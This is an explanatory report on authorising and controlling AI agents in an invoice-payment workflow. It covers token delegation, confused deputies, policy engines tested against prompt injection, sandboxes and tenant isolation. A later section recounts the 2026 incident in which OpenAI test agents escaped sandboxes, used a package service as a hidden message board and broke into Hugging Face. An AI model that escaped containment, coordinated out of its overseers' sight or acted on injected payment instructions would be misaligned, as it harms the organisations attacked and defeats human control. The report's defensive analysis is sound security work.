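Token exchange allows this narrowing but doesn't require it. Jones and colleagues suggest limited scopes and short lifetimes to protect against abuse, but leave the policy to whoever runs the server. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) notes that a program can even receive a broader scope than an intermediary in the chain had. So B has to configure its server to refuse any request for a broader scope than the previous token's.

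Under the standard, revoking Visser's token doesn't automatically revoke tokens that agents have already obtained with it, which is a good reason for the payer's token to expire after two minutes. The accounting system also has to ignore earlier actors when it decides on access, because Jones and colleagues define them as "informational only". B therefore needs a separate policy check on the checker's result to enforce the rule "pay only what the checker has passed", and can't rely on finding the checker's name in the token.

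Preprints disagree on how much of the original chain survives token exchange. The standard provides a nested field for recording the chain, though a server may leave it out. *AIP* (2026), which proposes an identity protocol for agents, therefore overstates the problem when it claims that token exchange leaves no record. *Bounded Agents* (2026) more accurately states that the field records who took part but does not reduce what each of them may do.

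Narrowing also doesn't keep track of totals. If the server issues two tokens under a grant of 2,500 euros, each with a ceiling of 2,500 euros, both are within the grant, but together they permit 5,000 euros of spending. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) finds this limit in the AIP protocol, where the spending ceiling applies to each token and the surrounding software has to keep the running total. The accounting system is the natural place for B to keep that total because it already records payments.

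### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program that uses its own privileges on behalf of someone who lacks them. Hardy introduced the name in a 1988 article. Agents are especially prone to this problem because they take requests in ordinary language from many people.

Suppose the payer at B has a standing permission to pay any supplier, and every employee can send it messages. A sales assistant who has no right to make payments asks it to settle a 1,900-euro invoice from a friend's company. The accounting system receives the payer's request, confirms that the payer has permission, and creates the payment, without anyone having stolen a password or broken into a system.

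To fix this, B makes the decision depend on the requester as well as the agent. It removes the payer's standing permission, so the payer can pay only with a token obtained on behalf of the person asking. The sales assistant has no right to make payments, so the authorisation server issues no token. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) bases its framework on the same principle, that an agent can reach a resource only through a chain of delegation starting with a user who may access it. The agent's own limits still apply. If the finance director asks the checker to make a payment, the server should refuse, because the checker is not supposed to pay anyone.

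This design doesn't help when the requester has the necessary rights. Visser may pay invoices, so an instruction hidden in one of her invoices would run with her permissions. Limiting the payer's token to one invoice, one amount and one account protects against this.

### Checking authority over a whole run

Even well-designed tokens do not fully control how an agent combines actions. *Bounded Agents* gives the example of a token that permits reading documents and sending email, but cannot express a rule against using them together to send confidential data to an outsider.

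*Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows* (Zhang, Lee and colleagues, September 2026) tests one way to close this gap. In its example, an assistant has access to a calendar, email and internal messages, and the user asks it only to find free meeting slots. The assistant reads the calendar, then searches related emails, infers a conflict and sends a message to reschedule. Every call passes the ordinary permission check, but the user authorised only the calendar lookup. Zhang and colleagues call this "authorization drift". It happens within a single run, unlike behavioural drift, which develops over time.

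Their guard runs in the software that issues the tool calls. It starts from a grant, which records the actions, data and purpose the user authorised, along with any conditions or further delegation. Before each call, it works out what the agent is about to do from facts the software has observed, and disregards the model's own explanation. It then finds the earlier step that produced the call's input and checks that the call stays within the authority remaining after that step. If it doesn't, the guard blocks the call, and no later step can build on it.

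| Test | Material | With the guard | Comparison |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Synthetic workflows | 1,248 workflows, of which 1,008 called for a block | Missed none | The best simpler check missed 509 |
| Plans written by a language model | 898 decisions in 300 workflows | Blocked 207 of 223 (92.8%) | The best simpler check blocked 163 of 237 (68.8%) |
| Replay on a real MCP file server | 29 steps from 14 plans | Stopped 9 steps, with no unsafe effects | Without any guard, 5 unsafe effects |

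The perfect score is the least informative of these results because Zhang and colleagues derived the correct answers from the same rules that the guard enforces. It mainly shows that they programmed the rules correctly. The second test is better evidence because the model that wrote the plans had not seen the rules. But it includes only decisions whose correct answers followed from explicit facts about the tool calls, and unclear cases would probably be harder. The totals of 223 and 237 differ because each check includes only the decisions reached in its own runs.

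Speed is unlikely to be an obstacle. The guard checked 99% of steps in under 0.4 milliseconds each, but it kept its records in memory, and writing them to permanent storage would take longer.

The prototype has a serious drawback for the invoice workflow because it blocks any step that draws on more than one earlier step. The checker's job is to compare an invoice with a purchase order and a supplier record, and it may well have fetched these in separate calls. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the prototype can reject such legitimate combinations, and leave a rule for merging them to future work. The guard also does not check the initial grant, so it would not detect that Visser's was too broad. All the traces were synthetic or replayed, and the study does not measure how often agents exceed their authority in real companies.

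### Requests from another organisation's agents

Suppose A also sells goods to B. One of A's agents contacts B's checker to ask why an invoice for 6,200 euros is still unpaid, and adds that B should pay it into a new bank account.

A signed agent card would let B verify that the agent belongs to A. It would not show that anyone at A had authorised the request, or that B allows suppliers' agents to make requests like it. Before B's agents act, B should therefore verify that:

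- the token comes from an authorisation server that B has agreed to accept for A;
- A's server issued the token for use at B, and it has not expired;
- the agent presenting the token is the one that it identifies as the current actor;
- B's own rules allow A's agent to do what it asks.

A's agent should also confirm that it has reached B's agent and not an impostor, and that the employee it represents may share the invoice data with B. The token it sends should work only at B, so that anyone who stole it from B's systems could not use it against A.

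None of this works between organisations that haven't set up federation, an arrangement about whose tokens and keys each will accept. Without it, *AIP* points out, one organisation's systems can't verify another's OAuth tokens. Once A and B have set up federation, A's agent can present its token to B's authorisation server, which issues a token of its own. Jones and colleagues mention this use of a token as a grant for obtaining access from a different server. A's token is evidence of who is asking, and B decides what that agent may do.

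B should make that decision under its own permissions because A's server can only describe authority at A. A clerk may have the right to release payments of up to 10,000 euros at A. If B gave her agent the same right, the 6,200-euro invoice would bypass B's manager. If B accepted permissions set by A, an intruder who took over A's authorisation server could also write any permissions into its tokens, and B would honour them. B's own rules might allow a supplier's agent only to ask about that supplier's invoices and submit new ones. B's checker would then explain that the invoice is waiting for a manager and pass the new bank account to an employee, who would call A on a number already in B's records.

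Running the same design will let the two organisations' agents understand each other's messages easily, but it gives neither organisation a reason to trust the other's requests more.

B may also have to rely on A to say which employee is behind the request. According to *AI Identity* (2026), no production-ready standard lets every system in a chain of agents trace the authority for a request back to the person who started it. A contract can partly make up for this by making A responsible for every request its agents make, whoever at A was behind it.

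### Standards and drafts

NIST has not yet published a guide that B could follow. Booth and colleagues proposed a project to demonstrate how existing identity standards, including OAuth, apply to agents inside a company. They took comments until 2 April 2026 and received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026). The project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", the page's term for AI), has a summary of the comments and a resource hub, but it lists no practice guide and still gives the project's status as "Soliciting Comments". The first phase also excludes external agents from untrusted sources, so it may not help much with requests from A to B.

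A community group at the OpenID Foundation, which develops identity standards, answered a separate NIST request for information in March and called identity infrastructure a critical and underexamined part of agent security (OpenID Foundation, 2026). Its comment sets no requirements. The foundation's AuthZEN specification is more practical. It defines a common way for one program to request an access decision from another, so B could replace its policy engine without rewriting every connection to it.

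At the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards, token exchange is a Proposed Standard and has the group's consensus behind it. The following proposals are individual drafts, which do not:

- "Transaction Tokens for Agents" would carry the user, the acting agent and the context of the task through a chain of calls. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* notes that it doesn't specify a running balance, so B would still have to add up payments itself.
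- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to represent agents that act for people across organisations. The April version carries an expiry date of 1 November 2026.
- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose rules for preserving and validating the chain of agents over several exchanges. Their June version carries an expiry date of 17 December 2026.

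B does not have to wait for these drafts to be finalised. NIST points out that short-lived tokens with a narrow scope, valid only at a named system, are available today. These tokens cover most of what the invoice workflow needs inside one organisation. The drafts matter more for work between A and B. If a supplier advertises support for "agent identity standards", B should ask which document and version it means, because a draft can change or lapse after the supplier has built on it.

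## Checking actions against an organisation's rules

The payer agent can hold a valid token for a payment that breaks B's rules. The token shows who granted the authority and its limits, but it usually doesn't show whether a manager has approved the payment or how much B has already paid that supplier today. A policy check has to look up these facts before the accounting system creates the payment.

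### From a written rule to a check

B's finance policy might contain the sentence "Payments above 2,500 euros need approval by a second person." To turn it into a check, someone at B has to:

1. Name the action. Here it is the tool call "create payment".
2. List the facts that the decision needs, such as the amount and the approver's name.
3. Choose a trusted source for each fact. An agent's own message is not a trusted source, because a misled agent may write "the manager has approved" when nobody has.
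4. Write down the decision: allow, block or send to a person.
5. Decide what happens when a fact is missing.

| Fact | Trusted source | Source to avoid | If the fact is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Amount | The payment request itself | The checker's summary | Block |
| Approval limit | B's local configuration | The agent's instructions | Block and alert the finance director |
| Person who started the run | The subject of the token | A name in the conversation | Block |
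| Approval | B's approval system | The agent's report of an approval | Send to a manager |

The last column matters because some programs treat a missing value as zero or "no". If the limit failed to load and the program treated that as "no limit", every payment would go through.

In pseudocode, the rule looks like this:

```
before "create payment":
    if the amount, limit or requester is missing:
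        BLOCK and alert the agent's owner
    if amount <= limit:
        ALLOW
    if a listed approver, other than the requester,
       has approved this supplier, amount and account:
        ALLOW
    otherwise:
        SEND TO A MANAGER

limit at A: 10,000 euros
limit at B:  2,500 euros
```

A and B share everything except the last two lines. Once a manager at B approves the 6,200-euro invoice, the payer proposes the payment again and the check finds the approval. If the bank account has since changed, the approval no longer matches and the payment goes back to the manager. B should also store each decision with the facts it was based on, so that an auditor can repeat it.

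If the policy engine is down, it can't check the agent's actions. Kaptein and colleagues argue that blocking them is the only acceptable default wherever a regulator requires guarantees. For invoices, blocking does little harm, because a supplier with 30-day terms will rarely notice an hour's delay.

### Rules on one call, on history and on origin

The rule above applies to one call at a time. Suppose the payer at A proposes two separate payments of 6,000 euros to the same supplier in the same run. Each is below A's limit of 10,000 euros, so the rule allows both.

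A rule on the run's history adds the two payments together, for a total of 12,000 euros, and sends the second to a manager. The first has already gone out by then, so the rule halves the possible loss but does not prevent it. At B, each payment would need approval on its own.

If the total covers only one run, a fraudster can spread invoices over two runs. A daily total from the accounting system catches this, but two runs might both read the total before the system records either payment. The system can avoid that by reserving the amount during the check. Kaptein and colleagues report a similar weakness in the software of Kyvvu, the company they are tied to. Its agents share information with a short delay, so the engine may miss violations when many agents run at once.

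The third kind of rule concerns where a value came from. Suppose the reader agent opens an email saying that a supplier has changed banks. It passes the new account number to the checker, which passes it to the payer. The payer has never read the email, and the amount and earlier payments look normal. A rule on origin blocks the payment because the account number came only from an email.

For regular suppliers, B can apply this rule by comparing the account with its supplier database. B needs to trace a value when it is acceptable from one source but not from another. For example, B may need to refund a customer who is not in the database. An account number that Visser typed in would be acceptable, but the same number from an email would not, so the software has to follow the number from one agent to the next.

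### How FORGE traces dependencies between agents

*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) describes FORGE, a program that can enforce all three kinds of rule. The paper is a preprint, first released in February 2026 and since revised.

FORGE's rules are in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. A Datalog rule has a conclusion on the left and its conditions on the right. In the following version for the invoice workflow, ":-" means "if" and a comma means "and":

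```
Deny(p)    :- Payment(p), Tainted(p), Account(p, n), not Trusted(n).
Tainted(e) :- FromEmail(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, f), Tainted(f).
Trusted(n) :- SupplierRecord(n).
Trusted(n) :- TypedByEmployee(n).
```

The first line denies a payment if untrusted content may have influenced it and its account number has no trusted source. The third line applies repeatedly, carrying the taint from the email to the reader's result, the checker's result and the payer's request.

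To apply such rules, FORGE works in four steps:

1. It records every message, tool call and tool result, and links each one to the earlier ones that may have influenced it. A model's answer, for example, depends on everything in its prompt.
2. When an agent proposes an action, FORGE holds the call and verifies the agent's credentials.
3. It waits until its record includes everything that led to the call, then evaluates the rules. A denial overrides any permission, and a default applies if no rule matches.
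4. It releases the call or blocks it. If it blocks the call, it sends the agent an explanation, and the agent can try again in a permitted way.

The same facts always produce the same decision, and no language model is used unless the rule's author adds one. Unlike the guard by Zhang and colleagues, FORGE also accepts steps with several inputs, such as the checker's comparison of an invoice with a purchase order.

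Datalog treats a missing fact as false, so a rule can miss an action that lacks the information it checks. The rule above denies a payment to an untrusted account, but it doesn't match a payment with no account number. Palumbo and colleagues found the same gap in their rule on destinations and added a second rule that denies an action with an empty destination field.

| Test | Measure | Without FORGE | With FORGE |
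| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent with access to secret files | Successful attacks in 5 trials | 5 | 0 |
| Drug-safety system with five agents | Unauthorised database queries in 15 trials | 40 | 0 |
| Airline customer service, three models | Tasks completed | 74.7% | 81.5% |
| Retail customer service, three models | Tasks completed | 86.3% | 87.4% |
| AgentDojo, a benchmark of prompt injection | Successful attacks | 14.1% | 0.9% |
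| AgentDojo | Ordinary tasks completed | 83.7% | 62.5% |

In the first test, the agent without FORGE leaked data every time, despite explicit instructions not to. FORGE was fast enough in the airline tests, where its median decision took less than a millisecond.

The main drawback is that the agent completed fewer ordinary tasks on AgentDojo. FORGE blocked some legitimate actions because its rules couldn't connect them to the user's request. Under a stricter set of rules, which blocked any consequential action after the agent had read untrusted content, the agent completed only 33.2% of ordinary tasks. Rules like that would make the invoice workflow useless, because every run starts with a document from outside.

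AgentDojo's attacks were fixed in advance, so the 0.9% attack success rate doesn't show how FORGE would do against someone who had studied its rules. Many of the attacks counted as successes were attempts that FORGE had in fact blocked. Without those, the rate was 0.2%, and the attacks that still succeeded changed only the agent's final text, which FORGE doesn't check. For example, one made the agent recommend the attacker's hotel. In the invoice workflow, an attack of this kind could falsely tell a manager that the checker had verified an invoice.

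Palumbo and colleagues also had a language model translate the airline's written policy into Datalog. Three of the ten translations performed as well as the handwritten rules on held-out tasks. One translation in the final set failed all five trials of a cancellation task. It required every customer to give an accepted reason for cancelling, although the written policy required one only for cancellations based on travel insurance.

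The error had gone unnoticed because blocking was the correct result for all three cancellations proposed in the recorded conversations. A rule that blocked every cancellation would have passed that test. B could make the same mistake if it tested its payment rules only on fraudulent invoices, so its tests should also include many payments that should be allowed.

### Scoring a whole run

Kaptein and colleagues define such rules more generally. They treat a policy as a function with four inputs: the agent's identity, the steps it has taken so far, the action it proposes, and shared information about the organisation's other agents. The function returns a number between 0 and 1, meant as the probability that the action would break the policy. Ordinary access control is the special case that uses only the agent's identity and the type of action.

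The policy engine combines the numbers from all the policies into one score:

v = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

If three policies each give 0.2, the combined score is 1 − 0.8³, or about 0.49. Depending on the score, the engine allows the action, pauses the run for a hint or a person's approval, or blocks the action and ends the task. A and B could share the policies but set different thresholds.

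Kaptein and colleagues acknowledge that many mild warnings can add up to a block. Twenty policies at 0.05 each give a combined score of 0.64. The formula also treats the policies as independent, which they often aren't. For example, a supplier's harmless change of accounting software may cause both a changed bank account and an unusual invoice layout.

A second difficulty is that nobody has yet shown that a score of 0.7 corresponds to a violation 70% of the time, so Kyvvu's software treats the scores as severity ratings. B would do better with yes-or-no rules for payments, the form Kaptein and colleagues expect most organisational rules to take. The engine would then need to keep only a few values for each run, such as the total paid and whether the checker has passed the invoice.

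Their advice on introducing rules is useful whether or not an organisation uses scores. The organisation first runs a new rule only to log what the rule would have done, then reviews a representative sample of runs before enforcing it. B could do this for two weeks while its staff continue to approve every payment.

### PolicyGuide: a second model that follows the procedure

Some written rules describe a procedure more than a limit. For example, a telecom company may require its staff to diagnose a fault, ask the customer to try a fix, and confirm the result before going further. *POLICYGUIDE* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) uses a second language model to keep an agent following such a procedure.

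Before deployment, a language model converts the written policy into a workflow graph, a chart of the required steps and branches. Kang and colleagues checked the graphs by hand. During a conversation, the second model reads the record before each of the agent's replies to the customer. It starts from the last saved position in the graph, moves through the steps the record confirms, and stops at the first one missing from the record. The agent then receives an instruction to do that step.

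Kang and colleagues tested PolicyGuide on simulated customers under three sets of rules. The table gives the share of tasks in which the agent succeeded in all four attempts.

| Rules | Tasks | Agent alone | With PolicyGuide | Added cost per task | Total time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 50 | 46.0% | 62.0% | $0.40 | 5.8 times as long |
| Retail | 114 | 59.6% | 61.4% | $0.34 | 5.6 times as long |
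| Telecom | 114 | 19.3% | 61.4% | $0.56 | 5.5 times as long |

The gain in retail was not statistically significant, so a retailer would have paid 34 cents per task and waited more than five times as long for an improvement that may not exist.

The three policies differ in structure, which probably explains much of the variation. By Kang and colleagues' count, 54% of the requirements in the telecom policy depend on the order of steps, compared with 4.7% for the airline and 3.6% for the retailer. Tests on a subset of 40 telecom tasks support this explanation. PolicyGuide succeeded in 67.5% of them, compared with 35% when plain policy text replaced the graph and 32.5% when the agent had the graph but no second model.

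The telecom gain may still be larger than other companies would see. Palumbo and colleagues left telecom out of their tests because the best published result already exceeded 98%. The unguided agent in Kang and colleagues' study passed only 38% of single attempts, so a better agent would have had much less room to improve.

The results suggest that one mechanism can work under several sets of rules, but that its value varies greatly between them. They do not show how well it would work at A and B, because the three domains also differed in their tasks and tools. A and B have the same task, and their main payment rule is a simple limit, so a workflow tracker would probably add little there. It might be more useful for a disputed invoice, if B's procedure requires staff to contact the buyer and then the supplier before releasing part of the payment.

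### Fixed rules and model judgement

PolicyGuide relies on a model's judgement, whereas FORGE mostly relies on fixed rules. Each suits different requirements.

| Requirement | Fixed rule | Model's judgement |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Payments above 2,500 euros need approval" | Exact | Adds cost and a chance of error |
| "Pay only into accounts on record" | Exact, if the record is correct | Adds cost and a chance of error |
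| "Contact the buyer before the supplier" | Works if each step leaves a record | Useful if the steps are only in conversation |
| "Pay only for what we ordered", with different wording on the invoice and the order | Limited to codes and keywords | Well suited |
| "Refer anything unusual to finance" | Impossible until someone defines "unusual" | Possible, but inconsistent |

A fixed rule produces the same error every time, so an auditor can reproduce it, but a fraudster who has found a gap can keep exploiting it. Fixed rules can also be too loose in some cases and too strict in others. *AgentBouncer* (2026), which tests defences for coding agents, reports that the static rules of an earlier system, AgentSpec, missed attacks and blocked harmless work.

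A model can give different answers to the same question, and the text it is judging may mislead it. *Parallax* (2026) tests a system that combines rules with a model. In its default setting, the system blocked 277 of 280 attacks. The model wrongly judged the other three actions harmless, including the deletion of a temporary file, which it rated as low-risk.

The two methods work best when the system first applies rules wherever the facts are exact, then uses the model only for cases the rules leave open. *AgentTrust* (2026) describes such a system, with 170 rules, seven patterns of multi-step attack and a model for ambiguous cases. Agent-Sentry compares an agent's actions with past runs, applies fixed checks to sensitive values and sends unclear cases to a model. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), Agent-Sentry stopped 94.3% of successful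 injections in two benchmarks and allowed 95.1% of harmless runs.

For payments, B should add a rule that the model may stop a payment or send it to a person, but may never allow a payment that another rule has denied. For example, a model could compare the wording of an invoice with the purchase order and answer "match", "no match" or "unsure". A fixed rule would send the invoice to an employee if the answer was "no match" or "unsure". If the answer was "match", the invoice would continue to the next check, where the 2,500-euro limit would still apply.

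### Wrongful stops

Every check stops some legitimate actions, and at high volumes even a small error rate stops many of them. Aegis, a system by Yuan and colleagues, inspects the contents of each tool call and applies an organisation's rules before the call runs. *Auditable Agents* (2026) reports that Aegis blocked all 48 attacks in a curated set and wrongly stopped 1.2% of 500 harmless calls. The median delay was 8.3 milliseconds, which is negligible compared with the seconds a language model takes to respond.

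At that rate, an organisation with 10,000 harmless calls a day would have 120 wrongful stops a day. This estimate is rough because it is based on only six wrongful stops. The true rate could plausibly be between 0.4% and 2.6%, or about 40 to 260 stops a day.

The perfect score against attacks is even less certain. The 48 test attacks came from known categories, while a real attacker can try variations until one works. Even for attacks of the same kind, blocking all 48 is compatible with a miss rate of about 6%. The harmless calls were database queries, file reads, web requests and text processing, so a company that mostly makes payments could see a very different rate of harmless calls being blocked.

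Attacks are also rare compared with ordinary calls. If five of the day's calls were attacks and Aegis stopped them all, its 125 stops would include 120 false alarms. An employee who released every stopped call without reviewing it would be right 96% of the time and would let all five attacks through.

Stricter settings block more legitimate actions. The default setting in *Parallax* blocked none of 50 legitimate actions. The strictest setting caught the last three attacks but blocked 36% of the legitimate actions.

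Wrongly blocking an action does not always make the task fail. In *AgentBouncer*'s tests, 3.42% of harmless tool calls had at least one request wrongly denied, but only 0.25% failed as a result. FORGE blocked at least one action in 68 airline trials, and the agent still completed the task in 52 of them. Coding and customer-service agents can often find another way to complete a task, but a blocked supplier payment usually has to wait for a person.

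### Approval by a person

Kaptein and colleagues argue that a person with the full context can exercise judgement that no policy function can replace. A manager at B may know that a delivery arrived damaged or that a supplier is about to go bankrupt. These facts may not be in any system the agents can read.

Approval can also fail when the manager is diligent. It comes at the end of a run, when the agent may already have broken a rule, for example by sending confidential prices to a supplier. An attacker may also lead the agent to the approval request through steps that each look harmless.

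The number of requests is the other problem. Suppose A and B each process 300 invoices a day. At the rates in the earlier example (4% at A and 19% at B), A's managers would receive 12 requests a day and B's would receive 57. If each request takes three minutes, that is 36 minutes of work a day at A and almost three hours at B. If B also sent its managers 120 wrongful stops a day, reviewing those would take another six hours.

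People under such pressure may stop reading the requests, which is known as approval fatigue, but the case for this rests mostly on argument. Kaptein and colleagues measure nothing, and NIST only draws an analogy with login prompts, so B can't use either source to set a safe number of approvals a day.

B can measure the effect on its own managers. Each month it could add a few test payments that a careful manager would refuse, such as one to an account number that differs from the one on record by one digit, and count how many the managers approve. The accounting system would have to reject these payments even if a manager approved them. The overall approval rate is less informative, because most requests are legitimate and even a careful manager would approve them.

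The request should contain the supplier, the amount, the account number in the payment, the account number on record and the reason for the stop. These facts should come directly from B's systems, because a misled agent could write a convincing summary of a fraudulent invoice. If nobody answers, the payment should stay on hold.

An approval should also apply only to the case that the manager considered. In the drug-safety test of FORGE, an approval counted only for the agent session that had requested it. The test did not measure human judgement, because an automated tool gave the approvals and FORGE instructed blocked agents to repeat the request until it was approved.

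### No consequential action without a check

Every consequential action must pass through a check before it takes effect, and the agent must not be able to skip the check. Security engineers call this complete mediation. An action is consequential if it moves money, changes a record or someone's permissions, or sends information outside the organisation. FORGE's formal guarantee depends on complete mediation and assumes that the recorded facts are accurate.

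Kaptein and colleagues distinguish enforced checks from voluntary ones, which an agent is supposed to request but can skip. PolicyGuide falls between the two because it intercepts the agent's first unauthorised change after each customer message but lets the change through if the agent immediately tries again. Kang and colleagues therefore warn against using it as the only control on high-stakes actions.

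At B, the accounting system could accept payments only from the program that runs the policy check. A sandbox can't replace that check. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) points out that sandboxes don't enforce spending limits or lists of approved recipients, so a well-formed payment to the wrong account can get through.

### Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Organisations can use an existing policy engine instead of writing their own. Microsoft's *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (2026), a launch post from April, describes a free, open-source set of seven packages. One package, Agent OS, is a policy engine that intercepts each action before it runs. It accepts rules written in YAML, a simple text format, or in the policy languages Rego and Cedar. Other parts of the toolkit provide agent identities, an emergency stop and approvals that require several people.

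The toolkit connects to common agent frameworks through their existing extension points, so A and B could add it without rewriting their agents.

Microsoft claims that 99% of the engine's decisions take less than 0.1 milliseconds. This can't be compared directly with the 8.3 milliseconds for Aegis, because that figure includes a network request to the policy service. Microsoft also presents the toolkit as the first to address all ten risks on a list by OWASP, an organisation that publishes security guidance. The post supports this by naming a feature for each risk, but it gives no rates of missed attacks or wrongful stops. The 9,500 software tests it mentions are not a substitute for those rates.

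Microsoft describes the engine as stateless, meaning it keeps no memory between decisions. So A would have to supply the running total from its accounting system or another store to catch two payments of 6,000 euros. The toolkit's defence against hijacked goals relies on a classifier that estimates an agent's intent, which can be wrong even if it always gives the same answer to the same input.

Before relying on the toolkit or any similar product, B could test it with an invoice for 2,600 euros, two for 1,500 euros each from the same supplier, and one for 900 euros with an account number that appears only in an email. The engine should stop the 2,600-euro invoice, the second 1,500-euro invoice and the 900-euro invoice before payment. B should also submit a few ordinary invoices that ought to go through, to check that the engine doesn't block everything.

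## Isolating agents and keeping organisations' data apart

A policy check examines the actions an agent requests, so it can't detect what a program does while opening a file. Suppose a fraudster sends B a PDF invoice that exploits a flaw in the reader agent's PDF software. The fraudster's code then runs on B's computer without making a tool call, so no payment rule applies to it. The code can read the files on that computer and send any keys it finds out over the network.

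A sandbox is an environment that limits which files, programs and networks an agent's code can reach. It usually contains the software that acts on the model's output, while the model itself runs on its provider's servers. For the reader agent, B could set these limits:

| What the sandbox limits | Setting for the reader | What this prevents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Files | The one invoice it is processing | Reading other suppliers' invoices |
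| Processes | The PDF software only | Starting a program that searches the network |
| Network | The harness only | Sending data to an outsider |
| Credentials | None inside the sandbox | Stealing the login to the accounting system |
| Computing budget | Two minutes and 20 model calls | A faulty file running up a large bill |

B also has to confine any MCP servers the agents use, because a harness's own restrictions may not cover them.

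### Four ways to separate code

The delays in this table are rough and depend on the hardware, so B should measure them on its own machines.

| Method | How it separates code | What stays shared | Strength | Cost | Added delay |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Process restrictions | The operating system limits what one program may open or start | The whole operating system | Weakest | Very low | Negligible |
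| Container | The program gets its own files and list of processes | The kernel, the core of the operating system | Moderate | Low | Usually under a second |
| Lightweight virtual machine | The program gets its own kernel on simulated hardware | The physical machine and the software that runs virtual machines | Strong | More memory and upkeep | From a fraction of a second to a few seconds |
| Separate cloud account | The account has its own administrators, keys and networks | The cloud provider | Strong against stolen keys, but no protection inside a machine | Mostly staff time | None per run |

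Containers on one machine share a kernel, so a kernel flaw can let code escape from any of them. In July 2026, agents in a test at OpenAI escaped from a container through a publicly known kernel flaw. OpenAI now requires virtual machines for high-risk or untrusted code, according to its technical report.

A virtual machine can fail too. Earlier that month, one of the agents had taken full control of the virtual machine around its sandbox and tried to reach the internet, and a separate network control blocked the connection. The agent later found another way out, but the blocked attempt shows why B should also enforce network limits outside the sandbox.

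### A choice for each invoice agent

The reader needs the strongest sandbox because it opens files from strangers. B should give it a new lightweight virtual machine for each invoice and delete the machine afterwards, so that nothing in one file can affect the next. At 300 invoices a day, two extra seconds per invoice add up to ten minutes of machine time.

If the checker receives only the fields the reader extracted and runs fixed database queries, a container is probably enough for it. If it can write and run its own code, for example to compare long spreadsheets, it should have a virtual machine as well. Neither will stop a misleading sentence in an invoice from influencing the checker, so B still needs its rule on bank accounts.

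The payer is dangerous because it can access money. It can run in a container that connects only to the policy-check program. B should put the program that holds the accounting login in a separate cloud account that no agent can administer. An intruder who took over the payer's container would then find no login there to steal.

If B can afford only one strong sandbox, the reader should have it.

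### The Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI (2026) disclosed its involvement on 21 July and published its technical report on 26 August. The tests measured how well models could exploit security flaws, and OpenAI ran them without some of the safeguards it uses for customers.

OpenAI meant to keep these agents off the internet and apart from one another, but they could reach an internal service that supplied software packages. The agents exploited flaws in this service to reach the internet and also used it as a message board.

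| Date | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in the package service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service; around this time, an internal team notices messages and forbidden internet access |
| 5 July | After an outage, OpenAI discovers that agents have gained administrator access to the service and takes it offline |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its security tests |
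| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and start a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into parts of Hugging Face's live systems |
| 19–20 July | A security alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it begins stopping the tests |

The research organisation METR estimates in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined the attack. According to OpenAI, agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, but did not affect OpenAI's own customer data.

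OpenAI had assumed that blocking direct internet access would keep the agents inside their sandboxes. But the package service had its own internet access, and many sandboxes shared a login for it. METR adds that the service does not keep its users' activity separate, so agents could notice one another before they began exchanging messages.

In response, OpenAI removed the package service from this research environment. It is also adding two independent layers of network limits, one at the sandbox and one in the surrounding infrastructure, and restricting or replacing other shared services. The only evidence for these changes comes from OpenAI, because METR's investigation did not cover them. The investigation was also limited because three researchers spent just six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents, which METR says are often unreliable, to analyse the transcripts.

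### What carries over to companies

These events happened in training and testing, so they provide little evidence of how often a company's agents would do something similar. An internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent and did not intend to release carried out most of the attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, which customers use, also took part, but with reduced safeguards.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports a later experiment in which the instructions and harness that ordinary ChatGPT users get could reduce models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in the same tests by a factor of more than 100. OpenAI ran this experiment itself, and B can't calculate how much risk remains because OpenAI doesn't publish the starting rate.

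The network weakness is more relevant to B. Companies' agents also share package services, file stores and log collectors, and any one of these services with internet access can provide a way around a block on direct connections. B should list every service that the reader's sandbox can reach, then find out what each of those services can reach.

Companies also give agents tasks the agents can't complete. In the test, 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. The checker could face a similar problem with an invoice that has no matching purchase order, though it could do far less harm. B should give it an acceptable way to give up, such as passing the invoice to an employee.

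### One shared service or a separate copy for each organisation

A supplier can run the invoice workflow for A and B as one service. Both organisations' invoices sit in the same database, each labelled with its owner, and every query must include a condition that selects only one owner's records. If a programmer omits that condition from one query, B may receive A's invoices. The leak would be serious if A also sells goods to B, because B could learn what A pays its own suppliers.

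With separate copies, A and B run the same code but have their own databases, keys and memory. The same forgotten condition would do no harm, because B's database contains only B's invoices. But the supplier has to update two copies and pay for computers that may sit idle at night.

A shared service can leak data between users even when the application's own code is correct. *The Privacy Boundary No One Tests* (2026), a post on the personal blog tianpan.co, describes a ChatGPT incident from 2023. When a user cancelled a request at the wrong moment, a fault in a software library could leave the reply in a reused connection and deliver it to the next user. Names, billing addresses and the last four digits of card numbers leaked over nine hours.

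For payments, A and B should insist on separate databases, keys and agent memory, even if they share the programs that process each request. Full separation is worth the extra cost if they compete or trade with each other. Subsidiaries that already share a finance department would gain less from it.

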